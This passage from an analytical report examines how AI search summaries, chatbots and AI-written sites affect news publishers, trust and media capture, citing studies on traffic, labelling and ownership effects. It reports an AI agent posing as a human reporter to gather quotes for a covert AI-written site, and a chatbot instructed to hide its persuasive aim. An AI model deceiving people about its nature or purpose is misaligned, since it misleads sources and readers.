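Four of the center's researchers later tried to allow for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) by controlling for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The difference remained, but they still make no causal claim. Two questions of the same length can call for very different amounts of reading.

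An experiment avoids this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In each group, over 95 percent noticed no change or weren't sure.

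On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, excluding ads, which is 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 among people who didn't see it. The share of searches with no such click was 72 percent with the overview and 54 percent without it. The two groups behaved almost identically on other searches, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction in clicks at 39.8 percent.

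The effect on all clicks is smaller, because only about 42 percent of searches triggered an overview. If people make 0.63 clicks on each of the other searches, as the control group did, overviews lower the average from about 0.622 to 0.525 clicks per search, or by about 16 percent.

Participants who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, so Google's summaries seem to have taken clicks from other websites without making search noticeably better. In Tegmark's capture story, by contrast, the Omegas win their audience with a better product. The overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, as they were more than 80 percent of the time. Their position wasn't random, so differences between searches may explain part of this pattern, but it suggests that whoever designs the page can redirect readers without offering them anything they value more.

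These results cover all kinds of websites, and the effect on news sites could be larger or smaller. The Reuters Institute points out that Google doesn't show overviews for some news searches, particularly about breaking stories, and puts a row of articles at the top instead. News sites may therefore lose fewer visits to breaking stories than to explainers and background pieces.

Google also redesigned its search box in May 2026, after the experiment ended. Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* reports that people can now ask a follow-up question under an overview, which takes them into AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Agarwal and Sen had sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Participants who stayed made far fewer clicks to publishers, but many others uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. People may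 be more willing to accept a summary on top of ordinary search than to give up ordinary search.

### The traffic that news sites have lost

Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 percent between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The figures come from Chartbeat, which sells audience-measurement tools to publishers. The fall was 38 percent in the United States. In the report that published these numbers, the Reuters Institute warned that "it is not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews", as quoted by the American news site Truthout.

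As a rough estimate from the experiment, overviews would explain less than half of the US decline if they reduced clicks to news sites by the same 16 percent as clicks to websites in general. They would explain even less of the change over that year, because Google already had overviews in November 2024. Part of the rest may be due to the news itself, since 2024 was an exceptionally big year for elections.

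The decline has since steepened to 40 percent in the year to July 2026, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). AI summaries had spread by then, but Google had also changed how it ranks pages. Digiday's *Google’s latest core update* reports that 63 percent of 79 American news sites became less visible in search results after an update in December 2025.

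Total readership held up much better. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that average weekly page views across the company's network fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion. More page views than before came from people moving within a site, or arriving from emails, apps and private messages. Chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of page views, far too few to replace the visits lost from search.

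How much traffic a site loses depends on how much it relied on search. Search engines supplied 21 percent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2025 and 12 percent a year later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. If search traffic falls by 40 percent, a site that got 21 percent of its page views from search loses about 8 percent of its total page views, and a site that got half of them from search loses 20 percent.

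Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60 percent of their search traffic over two years, while large publishers lost 22 percent. Large publishers are better known, and more of their readers visit their sites directly. If this trend continues, there could be fewer independent outlets even with little change in how much news people read overall.

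### McClatchy

Executives at McClatchy, which has 29 daily newspapers in 14 American states, told staff in November 2026 that unique visitors had fallen by 39 percent in a year and paid digital subscribers by 17 percent. The figures come from a recording and a photographed slide, reported in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). The executives said local journalism was no longer a viable business model. They presented four new websites, on subjects such as true crime and college sports, as part of a plan to rebuild the company around AI.

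McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists in September. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The News Tribune in Tacoma, Washington, lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools.

Hunter blames Google for much of the damage, but an anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs weren't about AI and reflected "business performance in some areas". McClatchy has large debts and has cut costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020, so readers may have left partly because there was less to read. American newspapers lost three quarters of their jobs in the two decades to 2025, according to a Northwestern University count cited by Truthout, and most of that period came before chatbots.

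We therefore can't judge from McClatchy's case how much harm AI search does, though the company's problems show how little a weak publisher can absorb a drop in visits. No AI company replaced what the News Tribune lost. Tacoma residents can ask a chatbot about city hall, but it has one fewer reporter's work to draw on.

### How accurately assistants pass on the news

The largest test of accuracy is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and rated almost 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with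 significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

The broadcasters were grading products that compete with them, but a smaller test by someone outside the industry's management also found poor results. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Québec's five most important news stories every day for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that they gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article. The chatbots summarised only 142 of those articles accurately.

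*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes how a Polish readership research body repeated the EBU's test and got similar results. Markowska warns that if quality doesn't improve and more people use assistants, the errors could damage trust in the media as well as in AI. A reader who sees a false claim beside a newspaper's name may blame the newspaper. Current error rates may be lower, because the BBC's part of the EBU study showed some improvement since its first test earlier in 2025, and the models have changed a good deal since then.

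Errors that don't consistently favor one side don't amount to slant. The choice of sources matters more for capture, because it determines whose reporting reaches the reader. In Pew's data, AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often. Together these made up 15 percent of the sources, while news sites made up only 5 percent. Ordinary search results had almost the same mix, so the summaries had much more effect on whether people visited a source than on which sources Google offered them.

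A chatbot's choice of sources can also help propagandists by mistake. In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were passing on material from Russian state outlets under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). People who would never visit such an outlet might still read its claims in a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's owner could favour some sources on purpose, but an outsider can reach readers without the owner's help if the chatbot picks up its articles.

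### Licences and lawsuits

AI companies pay some publishers to use their work, and the sums vary widely. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, while OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reports that in November 2026 Apple offered partnerships, on undisclosed terms, to more than 20 news organisations whose journalism would appear in its Siri assistant.

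A licence can keep a newspaper in business while making it more dependent on the AI company that pays for it. The invented newspaper that lost 30 percent of its subscribers to a free rival now loses $600,000 a year. A licence worth $1 million would give it a profit of $400,000, but the AI company could return it to a loss by not renewing. When the newspaper depended on 100,000 subscribers, no single subscriber could do that by cancelling.

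Agarwal and Sen add that a payment may replace lost advertising income but doesn't bring back the visits through which a publisher gets to know its readers and sells subscriptions. Large publishers can bargain for a licence, but most small ones can't. Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would restore much traffic. Google could still put a summary based on somebody else's article at the top of the page.

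Other publishers have gone to court. USA Today Co, the Seattle Times and Newsday are suing OpenAI, and a group of local publishers with some 400 titles is suing both OpenAI and Microsoft. CNN has signed a deal with Google and is suing Perplexity. A clear win on copyright would strengthen publishers' independence, because AI companies would have to pay for the work they use whether or not they liked a newspaper's coverage. But such a win is far from certain, and the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in the New York Times's lawsuit, according to Digiday's *Publishers are rebuilding their newsrooms for the post-Google era*.

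A lawsuit can also end in a licence. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a licensing agreement. Folha presumably got better terms than it would have without suing, but it now has the conflict of interest that Dragomir sees in such deals.

### Why an assistant still needs reporters

An assistant can summarise a council's minutes, and Moj Kraj's software already monitors thousands of public notices, but an assistant can't find out what nobody has written down. If a contractor bribed a councillor, the minutes won't mention it, and somebody has to persuade a witness to talk. If no reporter does, the assistant may give a fluent and accurate account of the official version.

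AI companies therefore have a reason to keep reporters employed, but each would prefer another company to pay. Once a newspaper publishes a discovery, other outlets repeat the facts, and every assistant can use them. A company that paid for the city hall reporter in Tacoma would improve its rivals' answers as well as its own. If nobody pays, all the assistants get worse together, so no company loses users to a better-informed competitor.

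Publishers could try to put pressure on AI companies by withholding their work. Agarwal and Sen note that AI answers might get worse if enough good publishers did this. But it would take a lot of coordination, and the publishers most in need of money would be tempted to sell a licence instead.

An AI company could also hire reporters itself and keep their work for its own assistant. That would give it an advantage its rivals couldn't easily copy, and residents of a town without a newspaper might welcome the coverage. But the same company would then employ the reporters, write the answers and decide which stories residents saw, and there would be no other newsroom in town to notice what was missing.

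## Can an AI-backed outlet earn trust and keep its owner hidden?

An AI company that hired reporters in Tacoma would still need residents to believe the reporting, and it would have to decide whether to put its name on the site. Tegmark's Omegas stay hidden and are still trusted. Somebody tried a crude version of this in the United States in 2025 and 2026, with a news site written almost entirely by AI. It had very few readers, and a watchdog exposed it within four months.

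### How much people trust news from AI

In 2026, 37 percent of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets surveyed, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Jim Egan, the lead author of the Digital News Report, says people still largely trust the news providers they know best. A new outlet doesn't have that familiarity.

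Only 20 percent of the public trust news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust it, compared with 17 percent of non-users. These figures are consistent if about one person in ten is a user.

The 44 percent is higher than the figure for news in general, but it comes from people who chose to use a chatbot. Using it may have built their trust, or they may have started using it because they already trusted it, and a single survey can't show which. Some users also have doubts. Those who click through to an original article are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news.

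Across countries, trust and use are more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. People come across news on social media while looking for something else, but they usually have to choose to ask a chatbot. Low trust is therefore an obstacle for a company that wants people to get their news from its chatbot. It is probably less of an obstacle for AI search summaries, which appear whether or not anyone asked for them.

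### What a label changes

An AI label can damage an article's credibility. In experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2023) found that labeling headlines as AI-written made people rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work. The label lowered accuracy ratings about a third as much as labeling the headline false.

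Campaigns that use AI to contact voters also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the same two countries to name an issue they cared about and imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk to them. Some participants read that they would talk to a human and others to a chatbot, and the stated aim was either to inform or to persuade them.

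On seven-point scales, the chatbot made the contact less acceptable to participants by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. It also worsened their opinions of the organisation behind the campaign by about half a point. Participants saw the chatbot as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds (0.19 and 0.27 points), but an openly persuasive aim had a much larger effect on that measure (0.87 and 0.79 points).

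Yet people were just as willing to take part when the campaign used a chatbot. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the United Kingdom, neither distinguishable from zero. The participants were reacting to a description, so we don't know how many would have answered a real message.

People can also disapprove of a message and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about one point smaller with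 the AI label than with the human label, a difference small enough to be chance, even though 94.6 percent of the participants who saw a label believed it.

The arguments relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may convince people regardless of who wrote the arguments. Few participants would have had strong views on the policies beforehand. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would matter more for an AI message full of personal stories.

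A more revealing disclosure did reduce persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

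The plain label probably failed because 98 or 99 percent of people in every group already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions did reveal something new, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say whether participants reacted to the aim itself or to the attempt to conceal it. Notices might also lose their effect when repeated, and people outside an experiment could ignore the chatbot.

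These results give an AI-backed outlet a reason to hide its owner and the owner's motives as well as its use of AI. A label disclosing the use of AI might reduce the outlet's credibility somewhat but do little to weaken its articles' effect on readers. A notice explaining what the owner wants readers to believe could weaken that effect a great deal. The effect of disclosing the owner's name falls somewhere in between. Readers who saw a well-known AI company's name above an article on AI liability could guess its motive, but the name of an unfamiliar holding company would mean nothing to most of them.

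### When a trusted outlet changes its line

The Omegas' plan assumes that viewers stay when the channels begin to push an agenda. On 25 October 2024, eleven days before the US presidential election, the Washington Post announced that it wouldn't endorse a candidate. Its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, but Jeff Bezos, the paper's owner, decided against publishing one. NPR reported within days that more than 250,000 subscribers had cancelled, about 10 percent of the total. In February 2025, Bezos said the opinion pages would now defend personal liberties and free markets, and NPR reported over 75,000 further cancellations in two days.

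So many readers can leave quickly when an owner openly interferes. But the Post's own journalists and competing outlets covered the decision, and a subtle slant wouldn't get that much publicity. The cancellations also don't show how the 90 percent who stayed reacted. Some may have agreed with Bezos, and others may have kept paying for the reporting while ignoring the opinion pages. The people who left were probably among the hardest for him to persuade.

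A publisher that depends on subscriptions would worry about losing a tenth of its subscribers. But the Post had already lost $77 million in 2023, and Bezos could afford to cover the loss. Readers who cancel can punish such an owner only by making the paper less useful to him.

Fox News lost viewers for almost the opposite reason. On election night in 2020 it was the first network to project, correctly, that Joe Biden had won Arizona. Many of its viewers were furious, and Donald Trump encouraged them to try smaller right-wing channels. On 7 December, Newsmax's evening host Greg Kelly drew 229,000 viewers aged 25 to 54, while Fox's programme in the same hour drew 203,000. Fox still had more viewers overall, but in January 2021 it fell behind CNN and MSNBC.

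Not all of that was a reaction to Arizona. People often lose interest in political news after their side loses, and the attack on the Capitol in January drew large audiences to Fox's rivals. Fox was the most watched cable news channel again within months. But messages disclosed in a lawsuit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, show that Fox's hosts and executives were worried about losing viewers, and the channel gave airtime to claims of election fraud that many of them didn't believe. In 2023 Fox paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle.

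The Fox case is a problem for the Omegas' plan to move each faction's channel gradually toward the center. Some Fox viewers switched after a single accurate but unwelcome report, because Newsmax was a close substitute that told them what they wanted to hear. The Omegas would first need to buy or outlast nearly every channel like Newsmax.

Both cases involve sudden changes that everybody noticed, so they are weak evidence about slow changes. *Israel Hayom* is a closer comparison, since many left-wing Israelis still read it after its front pages had moved to the right. But it was free, so readers who disliked its politics had no subscription to cancel.

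### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, got an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted a comment for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee, to appear on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. He already had a headline, asked loaded questions, and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies.

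In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen almost certainly didn't exist. The site had launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles on subjects including AI policy, drug prices, cryptocurrency and Senate elections. It promised "independent reporting" but named no reporters, editors or owners. Pangram, an AI detector, classed 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-written, 28 percent as partly AI-written, and only three articles as human-written.

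Detectors make mistakes, so the site's own code is better evidence. Acutus left parts of its internal editing system in files that every visitor's browser downloads. These parts included a button marked "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information the AI should use, and references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Johnston inferred from them that Chen was an AI agent whose job was to collect quotes. Many of the site's other quotes seemed to come from existing web pages.

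Anyone could also see each article's editing history at a public address on the site. An AI reviewer checked the drafts for style, sourcing and quote accuracy. The typical article took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last, and somebody published it about 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published all 42.

The site fooled some people, including the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who gave it a comment on hiring and wrote on LinkedIn that it was the work of "a number of independent journalists". The campaign group PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, had received a request from Chen in February about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism". It described the email in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

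Hardly anyone read the site, and Johnston found just four posts on X that linked to it. The site also let any publisher reprint its articles for free and included files that invited AI companies' software to read them. Chatbots have repeated claims from Russian state media and might have repeated the site's claims too, but Johnston doesn't report any case of this.

One reader commented under his article that Acutus was "largely inconsequential" and looked more like the work of someone unprincipled who knew little about journalism than a mastermind's plot. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* also calls the site a failure, and reports that it published nothing new after it was exposed. Better AI could fix many of its faults, but the article argues that a site people wanted to read would need a clearer subject, better writing and more human work.

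Still, Acutus ran for almost four months before anyone exposed it, and it might have lasted longer if it hadn't emailed an AI policy group. The rating company NewsGuard now tracks more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today. Few are likely to get an investigation as thorough as Johnston's.

### Who was behind Acutus

Johnston has strong evidence about Acutus's automation, but nobody has published a document showing who owned the site. He thinks a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, Novus Public Affairs, probably ran it. Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of the four posts on X. Acutus also quoted Hynes as an outside expert, and many of its articles suited clients listed on Novus's website. One article attacked companies that manage prescription drug benefits, ten days before Donald Trump signed a law restricting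 them. The drug makers' trade group, a Novus client, had lobbied for that law.

The alleged link to the AI industry runs through two more organizations. Novus listed a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-leads Leading the Future, as Fortune (2025) reported when the group launched. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise unlimited sums. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

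Johnston concluded from this chain that what he calls "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding Acutus. The site's AI articles repeated the super PAC's arguments, but only about 15 percent of its articles were about AI. A PR firm could have run the site for a dozen clients, none of whom owned it or knew how it worked. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the links "not a smoking gun". Johnston also has a personal stake, because he says the same political network targeted him through an anonymous account.

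Leading the Future denied using the site. In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, the group said, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article". It added that an outside vendor appeared to have used Acutus without the group's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. If that is right, somebody working for the super PAC used Acutus, but this doesn't establish who owned the site or whether the super PAC's leaders approved.

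OpenAI denies any role in Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated personally, and that it neither directed the group nor could see into its operations. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's advocacy arm, Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". A spokesman for the super PAC replied that OpenAI had never given money to any part of it. Even if Leamer was right, his message was about Build American AI and doesn't connect OpenAI to Acutus.

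### What an outlet has to disclose

In the European Union, Acutus would have had to name its owners. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires outlets to publish their legal name and the names of owners whose stakes let them influence strategy. Outlets must also name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if they do so through other companies. News outlets have to disclose conflicts of interest that could affect their coverage.

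Influence that doesn't involve ownership is harder to detect. An AI company might lend an outlet money, sell it cheap AI or pay a PR firm to place articles in it. The rule on conflicts of interest may cover some of these arrangements, but it depends on the outlet reporting them. The act covers services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or press publications, so a general chatbot that answers questions about the news probably falls outside it.

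Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure of AI use but not of ownership. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Publishers must disclose when AI generated a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Redazione Zero, the Italian site that publishes without human review, would therefore need a label. RuntimeWire, whose founder approves its articles, probably wouldn't need one if it operated in Europe. If Acutus operated there, its operator might claim that its quick corrections counted as review, and a regulator or court would have to decide how much attention a review requires.

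The disclosure that halved persuasion in the British experiment was different from both of these. EU rules on political advertising require something closer to it, since advertisements must name their sponsors, but the rules don't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending this idea to persuasive AI, with disclosures that auditors can check. A notice that listed a chatbot's instructions could still omit a slant it acquired in training, such as the hidden loyalty in Kastner's scenario.

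American law has no general rule that a news website must name its owners. A 1912 law requires newspapers that use discounted periodical postage to print their owners' names once a year, and broadcasters must report theirs to the Federal Communications Commission, but neither requirement applies to outlets that publish only online. Federal election law also exempts ordinary news stories and editorials from campaign spending rules, unless a party, political committee or candidate controls the outlet. A super PAC that secretly ran a news site could therefore be breaking the law, even if an AI company could legally do the same.

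State laws on AI are mostly narrow. New Hampshire, whose politics Acutus often covered, restricts deceptive deepfakes in political advertising within 90 days of an election unless they carry a disclosure, according to AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)* (2024). That wouldn't apply to an AI-written article with no faked picture or recording. California bans bots that pretend to be human to sell something or influence a vote, which wouldn't seem to cover Michael Chen's requests for an interview.

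### What proxies can hide

Rules about owners work badly if the named owner is a front. The Buckeye Bulletin appeared in Ohio in spring 2026 and praised Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor. It had no bylines, advertising or subscriptions and didn't say who paid for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy's Amy Acton ad* (2026) traced the site through Meta's advertising data to the Lincoln Media Foundation, a non-profit linked to a Republican donors' club in California. Readers who learn this still don't know which donors paid.

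Donors can legally stay anonymous by giving to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups such as Build American AI. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that these groups don't have to report who funds them. If they buy campaign ads in federal elections or give to a super PAC, the required public record names the group but not its donors.

Companies can hide where money goes as well as where it comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If a campaign filing names only such a corporation, the public can't tell whether the money then went to, say, a TV station or a site like Acutus.

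An outlet can also disclose its owner where few readers will notice. One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, runs at least six sites that look like local news, including the Alaska Navigator. According to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, the Navigator reveals its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. Its web address was registered in March 2026, but it carries an article dated January, which makes the site look older than it is. Source code shows that its operators added the article with a tool for creating dummy content.

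Both sites' advertising exposed them, because Meta publishes data about political ads. In 2024, the Lincoln Media Foundation's earlier sites spent more than $63,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads and got up to 18 million impressions, or about $3.50 per thousand. An impression means only that an ad appeared on someone's screen. Acutus didn't advertise, so it left no such record, but it got far less attention.

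Some sites do find readers without paying for them. Slay News, another site with an invented reporter, publishes sensational stories that people share. Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* found that in March 2025 some Facebook posts spreading the site's health misinformation drew tens of thousands of reactions, comments and shares. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, shared a false Slay News story about Covid vaccines on X, where his post got more than 140,000 views. An outlet that wanted a reputation for accuracy couldn't use stories like these, and careful reports on the city council would probably spread more slowly.

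## Does owning news outlets change coverage and votes?

The Wire by Acutus had to build an audience from scratch and never did. Someone who buys an established outlet already has an audience, but still needs the journalists to report differently and the audience to vote differently as a result. Researchers have good evidence on both steps, mostly from television. The clearest study of coverage follows local American stations that changed owners. The best-known studies of votes concern Fox News, which Rupert Murdoch's company launched rather than bought.

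Comparing an outlet's coverage before and after a sale isn't enough to show what the new owner changed. For example, stations give national politics more airtime as an election approaches, whoever owns them.

### What Sinclair did to the stations it bought

Sinclair Broadcast Group is one of the three largest owners of local television stations in the United States. It produces conservative "must-run" segments centrally and requires its stations to air them. On 1 September 2017 it bought 14 more stations from Bonten, a smaller company. Ten of those stations had their own news programmes.

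The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain published a study of this purchase in 2019. They collected transcripts of weekday news from 743 stations and used software to sort them by topic. They measured how the news changed at the stations Sinclair bought after the sale, then subtracted the change at other stations in the same areas. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of events that changed the news on every station in an area, such as that autumn's hurricanes. It also removes lasting differences between stations, which would matter if Sinclair had picked stations that already covered a lot of national politics.

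The stations Sinclair bought gave national politics about 3 percentage points more of their airtime, an increase equal to a quarter of the average station's national coverage, and local politics about 1.5 points less. In a half-hour programme, that is 54 more seconds of national politics and 27 fewer seconds of local politics. Their coverage also moved to the right. Martin and McCrain scored it by how often it used phrases typical of Republican or Democratic members of Congress, and it shifted by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical station and the average. That shift is large for local news, where most stations sound alike, but small by the standards of Congress.

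Some of the change probably had more to do with money than politics. Sinclair can air one report on Congress on all its stations, but a report on a town's school board is useful only there. Sinclair's new stations gave more time to national politics of every kind, including the scandals around Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner might have played down. Cost can explain why Sinclair made the segments centrally, but not why it made them conservative.

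In the first few months, the stations lost about 600 households from a typical audience of 25,000, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The data don't show whether viewers left later. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had much smaller news audiences than their local competitors, but part of that gap may have existed before Sinclair bought them. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) found that the company tends to buy stations whose news has low ratings.

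Their study also compares Sinclair with its two largest competitors, Nexstar and Gray, using purchases made between 2010 and 2020. Mentions of local places fell by about 10 percent after Sinclair bought a station and rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought one. Gray's purchases made no clear difference. Each company owns roughly a hundred stations affiliated with the main networks and faces the same economic pressures, so the change in coverage after a sale depends heavily on the buyer. Viewing again changed very little, and for Sinclair the data rule out a fall of more than about 2 to 3 percent. Martin and colleagues point out that an owner who interferes with the news has less to fear if viewers don't respond.

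The purchases had no detectable effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress. This is probably because American rules generally let a company own only one of the four most-watched stations in an area, so most people were watching something else. Purchases of stations with a larger share of the local audience had larger effects on knowledge. Another rule stops any company from reaching more than 39 percent of the national television audience. Neither rule covers websites or chatbots.

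Other researchers have linked Sinclair's purchases to attitudes toward national politics and to vote shares in presidential elections. But the evidence on votes is stronger for Fox News, because several teams have studied its effect with different methods.

### How many votes Fox News moved

Fox News launched in October 1996, and cable companies added it town by town. By November 2000, 20 percent of American towns had it, often while similar towns nearby did not. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel. They compared towns within the same congressional district or county to avoid comparing, say, rural Texas with Boston. They found no sign that the towns with Fox had already been moving to the right before it arrived.

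Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. They also gained in Senate races, so the channel seems to have shifted people's general outlook and not only their opinion of George W. Bush. Turnout rose too, especially in more Democratic districts, so some of the Republican gain may have come from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed home. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the total effect at about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election decided by Bush's 537-vote win in Florida.

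The persuasion rate is much less certain. The published paper estimates that Fox convinced between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, while an earlier draft gave 3 to 8 percent. A companion chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives 4 to 8 percent as its main estimate. The range is wide because surveys measure the audience in different ways, which also affected the estimates for *Israel Hayom*.

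Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Ladd questioned the result in 2014. They matched about 22,600 people from a 2000 election survey to the cable channels available where they lived, and found that access to Fox had no clear effect on voting intentions overall but raised support for Bush among Republicans and independents. If they are right, Fox mostly strengthened Republicans' loyalty and won over some independents, but converted few Democrats. Their survey might also have been too small to detect an average effect of half a point.

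Martin also studied Fox, with the economist Ali Yurukoglu. By the mid-2000s most cable customers could get the channel, so comparing towns with and without it no longer worked. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox's channel number instead. People flicking through channels tend to stop at the lower numbers, so Fox gets more viewers where its number is low. To check that cable companies hadn't given Fox low numbers in conservative places, Martin and Yurukoglu looked at satellite customers in the same areas, whose channel numbers didn't depend on the local cable company. Those customers didn't watch more Fox where its cable number was low.

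Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched it for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of its position in the channel lineup. They then used a model of how viewers choose channels and change their minds to estimate the vote without Fox. According to The Emory Wheel, the student newspaper at Martin's university, the channel added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect of removing a channel was "larger than we expected".

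These totals deserve more caution than the 0.3 points. If every minute had the same effect, the average voter would have had to watch an extra 53 minutes of Fox a week to produce 6.34 points (6.34 divided by 0.3, times 2.5). The model is more complicated than that, but it still extrapolates from evidence about a few minutes of viewing to the removal of a whole channel.

Later work supports the direction of the effect. Elliott Ash and colleagues reported in 2024 that a better channel position for Fox also helped Republicans in races for Congress and governor. The effect grew between 2004 and 2016 and then levelled off. In an experiment during the 2020 campaign, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid some regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month. Watching CNN changed some of their opinions and what they knew about current events. Two months later, most of them had gone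 back to Fox and most of the effect had faded.

Because the effect fades, anyone who wants to capture the news would have to keep the audience watching. In an early draft of their paper, Martin and Yurukoglu simulated an owner who chose each channel's slant to move votes instead of to attract viewers. This owner could shift vote shares a lot but lost some viewers. A commercial broadcaster might not accept that, but an owner with profits from elsewhere could, as Sheldon Adelson did in Israel.

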